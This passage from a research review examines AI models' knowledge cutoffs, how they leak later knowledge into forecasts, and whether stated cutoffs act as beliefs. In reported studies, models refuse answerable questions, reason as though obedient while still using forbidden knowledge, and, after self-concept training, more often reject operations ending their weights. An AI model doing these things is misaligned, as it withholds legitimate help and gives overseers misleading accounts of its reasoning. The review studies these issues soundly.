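Asai and colleagues added a step to the first version of Gao's instruction. In one variant, the model first states its cutoff in a short sentence. In another, it first recalls relevant facts and their years. The table shows how often three models chose the right answer to the questions about consequences.

| Model | Instruction alone | Restates cutoff | Restates cutoff, then recalls dated facts | "Let's think step by step" |
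|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 53% | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 65% | 66% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 68% | 70% | 61% |

Together, the two steps gained 9 to 20 percentage points. On direct facts, they gained 12 points for Llama and 10 for GPT-4o but lost 2 for gpt-oss-120b. Success also depends heavily on which questions are asked. If a changed answer counts as success, GPT-4o succeeded on 57 per cent of the consequences here with the instruction alone, compared with 14 per cent in the original study. Asai and colleagues had kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly without a cutoff.

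The gain from restating the cutoff is some evidence that what a model states about its cutoff affects which knowledge it uses. The gain could also come from repeating the instruction just before the answer. A prompt in which the user repeats the instruction would distinguish these explanations, but the study does not include one.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, after checking that the model could date them. With cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event, the model correctly answered "No" 72 per cent of the time with the instruction alone and 90 per cent with both extra steps. Because the right answer was always "No", a prompt that only made the model more likely to say "No" would also have raised the score.

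### Pretended and real ignorance

Forecasts can reveal smaller effects of later knowledge, because a model gives a probability instead of choosing an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 resolved yes-or-no questions (470 by another count in the paper) from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the earliest cutoff of any of the models, April 2024, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The rest were meant to have resolved after the latest cutoff, January 2025, so that the models could not know the outcomes. The instruction was to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, so the models had to pretend not to know the earlier outcomes.

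The study measures accuracy with the Brier score,

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the probability the model gives and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and about 0.24 on the later ones, where they did hardly better than if they had always answered 50 per cent. The instruction closed 48 per cent of this gap, which would put their average on the earlier questions at about 0.17. An introductory diagram in the paper gives 0.13, but 0.17 fits better with the remaining gaps the paper reports for groups of models.

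| Models | Gap with the instruction | Gap with the instruction and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Visible reasoning therefore did not help once models were given the instruction, and reasoning models had larger gaps than other models. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models' training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that looks obedient. But these models may have known more outcomes to begin with. Comparing how well the two groups suppress knowledge would require the share of each group's original gap that the instruction closed.

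In the reasoning models, 98.8 per cent of the written reasoning did not refer to anything after the declared date. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100 per cent chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. Removing such cases would still leave most of the inflated scores.

A gap of zero is too strict a standard for success, because even a model that fully followed the instruction might do worse on the later questions. The earlier questions resolved within 16 months of the declared date, and the later ones mostly two years or more after it. Comparing two models on the same questions with the same declared date avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions too recent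 for either model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the late 2024 questions therefore probably came from training data that included the outcomes.

### Dates that bring back memories

Telling a model that it is September 2008 may also prompt it to recall what happened that autumn. In HindsightBench, Jia tested this on 15 models without asking them to ignore anything from their training. The models received monthly snapshots of the US economy from January 2005 to June 2026, each limited to figures published by then, and proposed trades betting on a rise or a fall. One version of each snapshot hid the date and any clues to it, and another added only the date.

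Jia compared how often the models bet on a fall in 11 crisis months and in 36 calm ones. The effect of the date is

(crisis − calm, with the date) − (crisis − calm, without it).

As an invented example, suppose that a model given the date bets on a fall 70 per cent of the time in crisis months and 30 per cent in calm months, a gap of 40 points. Without the date, it does so 45 per cent of the time in crisis months and 35 per cent in calm months, a gap of 10 points. The effect is the difference between the two gaps, or 30 points.

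All six models from 2026 showed an effect, of 14 to 33 points, and so did four of the five from 2025. None of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect showed one. In another version, Jia gave the snapshots dates 66 months away from the true ones, and the models' pessimism tended to follow the false dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 50 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones.

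The date evidently leads the model to recall the period, but not necessarily what came next. Six of the crisis months run from September 2008 to February 2009, when any analyst knew there was a crisis. The size of the effect also depends on technical settings. For Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 19 to 6 points when the same weights ran at higher numerical precision.

Jia measured effective cutoffs with the separate test, in which a model recalls outcomes when given only a date. Jia asked most models 20 times per month and took the cutoff to be the last month in which a model gave an outcome more than 10 per cent of the time. Jia applied this rule only to models whose recalled directions were right more often than chance, which excluded three small Llama models. The other 12 models had cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Of the seven with an official cutoff, the measured date was three to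 eight months earlier than the official one for five, the same for Llama 3.1 70B and a month later for GPT-5.4 mini. The measured cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5 was October 2024, four months before both Anthropic's reliable date and the boundary measured by FinCutBench.

### Economic figures from forbidden years

An instruction's position in the input can matter as much as its content. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for quarterly US economic growth from 1990 to 2023 and told it not to use any information from after 2010.

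| Place of the instruction | Average error, 1990–2010 | Average error, 2011–2023 | Refusals, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.11 points | 0.05 points | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 0.22 points | 0.61 points | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 0.27 points | 0.59 points | 38 of 51 |

When the instruction to answer as of an earlier date was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o was more accurate about the forbidden years than the permitted ones. When the same instruction was in the user's message, GPT-4o mostly refused to answer, and the answers it did give had larger errors. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress the first result, but the refusals and larger errors show that an instruction can have a large effect.

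Those larger errors are hard to interpret because the model may have made a real forecast, or it may have remembered the figure and answered as if it didn't know it. A correct answer is just as ambiguous, since it could come from skill or memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, one can't determine from answers given under such an instruction what a model trained only on earlier data would have said. Comparing these answers with answers given without the later knowledge can still show that an instruction failed, although it can't prove that one worked.

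In another test, researchers told GPT-4o to give the S&P 500's closing level without using any information from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81 per cent, compared with 0.61 per cent without the instruction and about 17 per cent for dates after its real cutoff. A model that followed the instruction and remembered the previous day's close would do about as well. When the researchers supplied the two previous closes for days after the real cutoff, the error was 0.64 per cent. The direction of the daily change is better evidence that GPT-4o didn't follow the instruction. It got the direction right 70 per cent of the time under the instruction, but only 54 per cent of the time after its real cutoff with the earlier closes supplied.

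In the Federal Reserve study, Crane and colleagues looked for subtler traces of later data. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for growth in a given quarter and told it not to use data from later quarters. They then checked whether its errors were related to surprises in the next quarter, measured as actual growth minus professional forecasters' predictions. In the data since 1990, after controlling for recent growth and the forecast itself, a surprise of one point went with an estimate about 0.16 points higher. They found no such relation without the controls, or over the whole period from 1960, and they call the evidence preliminary.

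Claude also made errors about when figures had come out. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it for the latest available release of each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2 per cent of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a release that had not yet come out. More often, it missed a release that was already out. Telling it to be less cautious reduced these omissions but made it name future releases more often.

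### Ignoring the instruction or failing to follow it

When the instruction was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o nearly ignored it. In most other tests, the instruction led to refusals, changed answers or worse forecasts, so the models were not ignoring it. Ignoring the instruction also would not explain why models succeed on direct facts and fail on consequences, since they would then fail on both.

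Another possible explanation is that a model tries to comply but cannot separate what it learned about the time before the date from what it learned about the time after. If so, it should do better when a question asks directly about the forbidden fact. A question about who is president makes it obvious that the date matters, whereas a question about the Tokyo Olympics does not mention the pandemic. The model would also make mistakes in both directions near the date, as Crane and colleagues found with release dates. Their results on growth figures are also consistent with this explanation. When they asked Claude for the first published figure, a mixture of about two-thirds first figure and one-third later revision best matched its answers, even though this prompt did not forbid any information.

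The second explanation is better supported, but missing dates can't be the whole problem. Llama 3.3 70B could date all 900 historical events and still failed to deny 28 per cent of them on average. When the model first recalled the cutoff and some dated facts, this fell to about 10 per cent, so part of the failure comes from not applying dates that the model has. Forecasts are a further problem because a remembered outcome can shift a probability without appearing as a separate fact that the model could date and exclude. This would explain why reasoning with no forbidden references still led to forecasts that were too good. It also fits the finding that the instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, where outcomes receive more coverage.

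Training may help where prompts are not enough. Zhang (2026), in *TEMPO*, rewarded two models for avoiding claims about events after a given date, and leakage fell from 2–13 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent. However, a model could learn to leave such claims out of its reasoning and still use the knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the same objection to any such training that outsiders can check only through a model's answers.

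### Testing forecasts on past events

Li and colleagues and Lopez-Lira and colleagues both recommend measuring forecasting skill with questions whose outcomes the model can't have learned. *WorldReasoner* (2026) is stricter and drops any question that opened before the model's cutoff, because the training data could contain early clues to the answer.

The cutoff used must be that of the specific model being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 could identify the year of 69 per cent of the undated snapshots that HindsightBench first treated as later than the model's knowledge. When Jia counted only snapshots from months after the model's measured cutoff, the share fell to 38 per cent (three of eight). A model's knowledge may still include scattered facts from after its measured cutoff or, as *OracleProto* (2026) notes, its published one, so the release date remains the safest starting point for a model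 without search.

This leaves few questions for the newest models, and a small sample can hide a large advantage from memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had only six quarters of growth figures from after GPT-4o's cutoff, so they advise against using a handful of recent questions to confirm a result based mainly on old ones. The loss of leaked answers also does not fully explain a drop in accuracy after the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that a model's legitimate background knowledge becomes less useful as events move further from its cutoff.

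Hiding names and dates is an unreliable alternative. GPT-4o identified the company in all 74 anonymised Apple earnings calls and in 31 per cent of those by small firms. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instead uses a prompt that tells the model to date every fact it cites and omit any it is unsure of. This makes it easier to find cited facts from after the specified date, but it can't reveal whether an outcome the model knows and doesn't mention influenced the forecast.

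Search can reveal outcomes even when the model's weights do not contain them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters search results by date, then has a language model check their content, because a page with an old date may include later additions. It also limits data tools to the permitted period and blocks the sites that report the outcomes.

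## Whether the gap shows a self-belief at odds with the beliefs in use

When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-3 for its cutoff, it gave October 2023, but it accurately answered questions about news up to December 2024. These two dates alone do not establish that the model believes one thing about itself and acts on another, though this may be true of some models.

### The argument

1. The model gives date A as the end of its knowledge.
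2. It correctly answers questions about events after A.
3. The date it gives expresses a belief about itself.
4. Its answers show what it takes to be true.
5. Therefore its stated belief about itself diverges from the beliefs it uses.

The first two premises are measurements, and the next two interpret them.

A model's stated cutoff is easier to check than most of its statements about itself. An error in a cutoff can be measured in months, but it is hard to say how wrong a model is when it describes itself as careful. The true cutoff cannot be later than the release date, and for some open models researchers can search the training data, as Cheng and colleagues did. Cutoffs also differ between models by years, so an answer that is right for one model is wrong for another. Other self-descriptions can be accurate without any self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compares models'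 self-descriptions with their behaviour, found that models largely agree on which subjects are hard. Only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation in capability was specific to a model, so a model could describe its own abilities fairly well by describing language models in general.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that one knows it

A person who says they stopped following football in 2023 may still be able to name the 2024 champions. They are wrong about how far their knowledge extends, but nothing they believe about the champions contradicts what they believe about themselves. A contradiction would arise only if they combined three beliefs: that the championship took place in 2024, that they know who won it, and that they know nothing about football after 2023.

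One example question from Pęzik and colleagues is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. If a model gives October 2023 as its cutoff and then answers Brian Thompson in the same conversation, its input contains the date of the event, the correct answer and the stated cutoff. But Pęzik and colleagues do not report asking for the cutoff and the news in one conversation, so Grok-3 may never have had the conflicting statements in its input.

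A defender of the argument can give up the claim of contradiction and claim only that the model's belief about itself is false, citing the model's own answers as evidence. Two separate measurements can support this weaker claim, provided that the stated date expresses a belief at all.

The same answers make this last point doubtful. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) adopts what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called a "maximally bland" sense of belief, in which we attribute beliefs to animals because it helps us predict what they do. It also tests whether changing one of a model's beliefs changes the others that follow from it. A model that believed its knowledge ended in October 2023 should decline to answer a question about December 2024. If it answers, we could say that its beliefs are inconsistent, or equally well that the stated date is not a belief, because it didn't affect the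 answer as a belief should. To decide between these descriptions, we have to know whether the stated date affects anything else the model does.

### Other meanings of "cutoff"

A model's stated cutoff could also mean the end of its reliable coverage, which is the earlier of the two dates that Anthropic has published for some models. The model's belief about its cutoff would then be correct even if its answers used some facts from the following months.

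This could explain a gap of a few months, but Grok-3's gap is 14 months. The changepoint method found no drop in its scores during that time, so it apparently covered 2024 about as well as earlier years. Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to judge because its stated cutoff, April 2024, falls in a period for which it declined almost half of the questions but answered the rest as accurately as those about earlier periods. Asking a model for the two dates separately would show which one its stated cutoff refers to.

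### Correct answers from inference

A model can answer correctly by guessing rather than remembering. It may know that an election is due and guess the winner, and GPT-4o may have guessed the day Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model knows about events after its stated cutoff.

Guessing cannot explain hundreds of correct answers to unpredictable questions. Pęzik and colleagues checked one model on 252 questions about events after its cutoff. It got full marks on 7.9 per cent of them and half marks on 10.7 per cent, so its average score was

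2 × 0.079 + 1 × 0.107 = 0.27 out of 2.

Grok-3 averaged 1.61 up to December 2024, six times as much, and its scores fell sharply after that. A stronger model would guess better, but this would not explain the drop, because events in early 2025 were not much harder to guess than events in late 2024.

### Old answers from models with new knowledge

It is less clear that a model's answers show what it takes to be true, because the same model can give outdated and current answers to nearly identical questions. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested this with a reform of 1 July 2025, when Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts. The study asked 67 models which province an old address belongs to. A model counted as knowing the reform if, when the question mentioned it, the model gave only the new province for at least half of the test addresses.

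At least 20 models had knowledge of the reform, but 14 of them gave the new province alone for at most 11 per cent of the addresses when the question contained no date or other hint. Adding "as of" and a recent month raised this share to as much as 100 per cent. The position of the date also mattered. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 per cent of the addresses. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never did so. This last comparison used 80 addresses that did not name the old province, so the models could not copy it. Phan and Nguyen ran it once per model and had not planned it in advance.

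The old answers may not be mistakes about the present, because a question that names an abolished district can prompt an answer based on the map that included it. When asked instead which province now covers the area of a former province, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the right successor for all 29 provinces that had each been merged into a province with a different name, without any hint about the date.

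A correct answer to a dated question is good evidence that the model has the fact, but it doesn't show that the model uses the fact elsewhere. For example, a model could state a cutoff before July 2025 and place every address in its old province. It would appear entirely consistent until someone added a date to the question.

### A belief or a learned phrase

The dates that models give often look copied from other models, since several match the official cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o. *Strangers to Themselves*, which did not ask about cutoffs, found that models' predictions of their own behaviour were also not very specific to the model making them. These predictions scored 0.24 on the study's measure of accuracy, compared with 0.28 when the question was about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, at 0.35, but that figure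 is an average over several models, which reduces random error. A fairer comparison is between how well each model's answers fitted its own behaviour and how well they fitted that of other models. The fit to its own behaviour was only 0.02 higher.

But a copied date could still be a belief. People learn their date of birth from others and repeat it in the same words each time, yet it counts as a belief because they also use it to work out their age or fill in a form. On this view, whether the stated cutoff is a belief depends less on its origin than on its effects.

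Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, developed a way to measure such effects for beliefs about the world. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields and asked for 16 different responses to each case. For example, they gave a model a patient's details and asked how likely chronic kidney disease was, whether to test for it, and whether to accept a bet on it. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with one number between 0 and 1, *z*, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they used

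log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *a* + *b* × log( *z* / (1 − *z*) ),

where *P* is the probability that the model chooses "yes", and *a* and *b* are constants for that decision. They estimated *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Weaker models were much less predictable.

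Smolin and Wilder did not test beliefs about the model itself, but the same standard could apply to a cutoff. A model would believe that its knowledge ends in October 2023 if that date predicted what it says when asked for its cutoff, which questions it declines, when it warns that it may be out of date, and when it searches. Grok-3's answers about 2024 fail part of this test, and nobody has reported results for the other parts.

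### When a stated cutoff changes behaviour

There is evidence that a stated cutoff can affect what a model does, though the best of it concerns cutoffs in the prompt. Adding a later cutoff to GPT-4o's prompt got it to answer a question it had otherwise deflected. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found a more general effect in two Llama 3 models. The software that formats conversations for these models inserts a line giving December 2023 as the cutoff, followed by one giving the current date. Zahran and colleagues changed the current date and measured accuracy on questions unrelated to time.

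No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. But when the researchers searched for harmful dates in any year, they found one in 3846 that reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 36.5 percentage points. The models often refused to answer, citing the dates, as in "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". For Llama 3.2 3B, 61 per cent of the answers that went from right to wrong on two of the tests were refusals.

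The dates that most reduced the 3B model's accuracy were in 1941 and 1963. Changing the stated cutoff to before those years removed most of the accuracy loss, so the cutoff was part of the cause. However, changing it to the year 3000 also removed 40 to 61 per cent of the loss, even though both years are still before that cutoff. An inference that today cannot be earlier than the end of the training data therefore does not fully explain the loss. Four other models also had a cutoff in their prompts and received dates before it, but none lost accuracy through refusals.

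These experiments do not show that a date learned in training has the same effect, but two studies of other self-descriptions suggest that it could. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on different accounts of what the models are, none of which mentioned preferences, intentions or actions. Training models to identify with their weights raised by 45 percentage points the rate at which they rejected an operation that would end those weights. In 72 of 75 comparisons across models and kinds of self-description, the results moved in the expected direction.

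The second study, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), is closer to the case of cutoffs. It trained ten open models on the reactions of a character with a certain belief about itself. Models trained to react as if they were incapable replied "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on factual questions they were able to answer correctly. A learned belief about itself can cause a model to withhold facts it has.

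Both studies deliberately trained the self-description, whereas a developer may include a cutoff in only a few training examples. When researchers taught Qwen3-32B both its official cutoff and facts from after that date, the model seldom refused to discuss those facts. A trained cutoff may therefore strongly affect one model and barely affect another.

### Two representations or one

If the stated date affects refusals, the model uses it too, so contrasting it with "the beliefs in use" is misleading. It may be better to say that the model has separate representations of both the date its knowledge ends, which affects what it says about itself and when it refuses, and the facts it knows, which determine its answers when it does answer. Similarly, fine-tuning or editing a model can change the current year it states but leave its verb tense almost unchanged. A wrong date can also make a model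 doubt true information. Gemini 3, for example, treated recent news as fiction in its reasoning, although that case concerned the current date more than the cutoff.

A single degree of belief can also explain some of this behaviour. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, a model with *a* = −2 and *b* = 2 for the choice between "I know this value" and "I do not know" would usually claim knowledge only when *z* is above 0.73. A threshold like this could lead GPT-5 to disclaim knowledge and still answer correctly, without a separate belief about what it knows.

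A high threshold for answering explains the stated dates less well. It would make a model cautious about uncertain facts from any period, but it would not make gpt-oss-120b give a cutoff two years too early. Separate representations of the cutoff and of the facts themselves fit the evidence better. To confirm this, researchers would have to change the stated cutoff and show that refusals change with it while the facts available to the model stay the same.

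### Three imagined models

Suppose that three models have the same training data, which ends in December 2024, and that all three give October 2023 as their cutoff.

Model A refuses every question about events after its stated cutoff. Its belief about its cutoff is false, but its behaviour matches that belief. Its weights may still contain facts from 2024. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes carrying information from having a belief, and by that distinction the unused facts need not count as beliefs.

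An outsider could easily mistake Model A for a model that knows nothing after its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that Mistral Small 3.2 gave only 15 answers about events in 2025, all of them wrong, as one would expect from a model that doesn't know about those events. Refusals also need not follow a cutoff. Almeida and colleagues report that the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 often refused questions about events from before its official cutoff. To show that Model A has hidden knowledge, a researcher would have to get it to answer, for instance by changing the cutoff in its prompt.

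Model B answers questions about 2024 accurately and without hesitation. Of the three models, it shows the clearest gap between its stated cutoff and its answers, and Grok-3 resembles it most. Whether this gap is a conflict between two beliefs depends on how the stated cutoff affects the model's other behaviour. If Model B also warns users that it cannot know about 2024, or searches for facts it already has, the cutoff functions as a belief and conflicts with the knowledge the model uses. If the model gives the date only when asked for it, the date is more like a memorised phrase.

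Model C also answers questions about events in 2024. When a user points out one of these answers, it replies that its knowledge must extend at least to that event. It thus resolves the initial divergence with information it already had but had not used. This would not be unusual, since Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs can change considerably as they reason.

The correction could also be mere agreement with the user. Gemini 2.5 apologised for having the wrong year and then kept reasoning from that year. Model C's correction would be convincing if the model gave the later date again when asked in different words and stopped disclaiming knowledge of 2024. Even then, it would probably give October 2023 as its cutoff in the next conversation, because its weights would not have changed.

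### A clean test

A clean test would use one model and put the statement, the answers and the conflict between them into one session.

1. Choose a fixed model with searchable training data. Remove search tools and any cutoff or current date from its prompt. Zahran and colleagues found that changing today's date from one plausible date to another switched a median of 6.6 per cent of answers between right and wrong, so even a harmless-looking date could affect the result.
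2. Ask for the last date in the training data and for the end of reliable coverage, as separate questions.
3. Ask about unpredictable events from three periods: before the stated cutoff, between it and the end of the training data, and after the end of the training data. Put the date in each question, and don't offer answer options.
4. Show the model its stated cutoff and one of its correct later answers, and ask what, if anything, follows about the cutoff.
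5. Ask for the cutoff again in different words, then ask more questions about later events.

The questions about events after the end of the training data measure how often the model guesses correctly. If it guesses right 8 per cent of the time and each guess is independent, it will get four or more of ten questions right by luck in about 0.6 per cent of sessions. Ten questions from the disputed period would therefore detect substantial later knowledge in one session, and many sessions would show how much the stated date varies.

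The test also needs two comparisons. In some sessions, the researcher should ask about the events before asking for the cutoff. If the model refuses more often after it has stated a cutoff, stating it affects the model's answers. In other sessions, the fourth step should use an answer about an event from before the stated cutoff, which gives no reason to change the date. A model that changes the date anyway is just agreeing with the user.

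The three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | After the model states a cutoff | After it sees the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Learned phrase | Answers about later events do not change | It may give a new date, but its other behaviour stays the same |
| One false belief about itself | It refuses more questions about later events | It gives a later date and refuses less |
| Two separate representations | It refuses more, but the answers it does give stay accurate | It may give a later date and still refuse, or return to the old date |

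The second and third rows could be hard to tell apart in a model that corrects itself completely. Fine-tuning a model to state a different cutoff would show whether the stated cutoff can change independently of the facts the model uses.

No published study appears to have run this test. FinDendro, by Qian and colleagues, comes closest, but the model is not shown its earlier answers or asked to explain any conflict between them and its claims. Their comparison of benchmarks lists Jia's HindsightBench as having no explicit claims of knowledge. The GPT-4o example from Paleka and colleagues is a single question without a control.

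*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) lists a related audit in which a model has to work out its own cutoff by reasoning, for example by going through dated facts in order until it is no longer confident. The researchers excluded this audit because their study was about making tests realistic, and the audit did not require deceiving the model.
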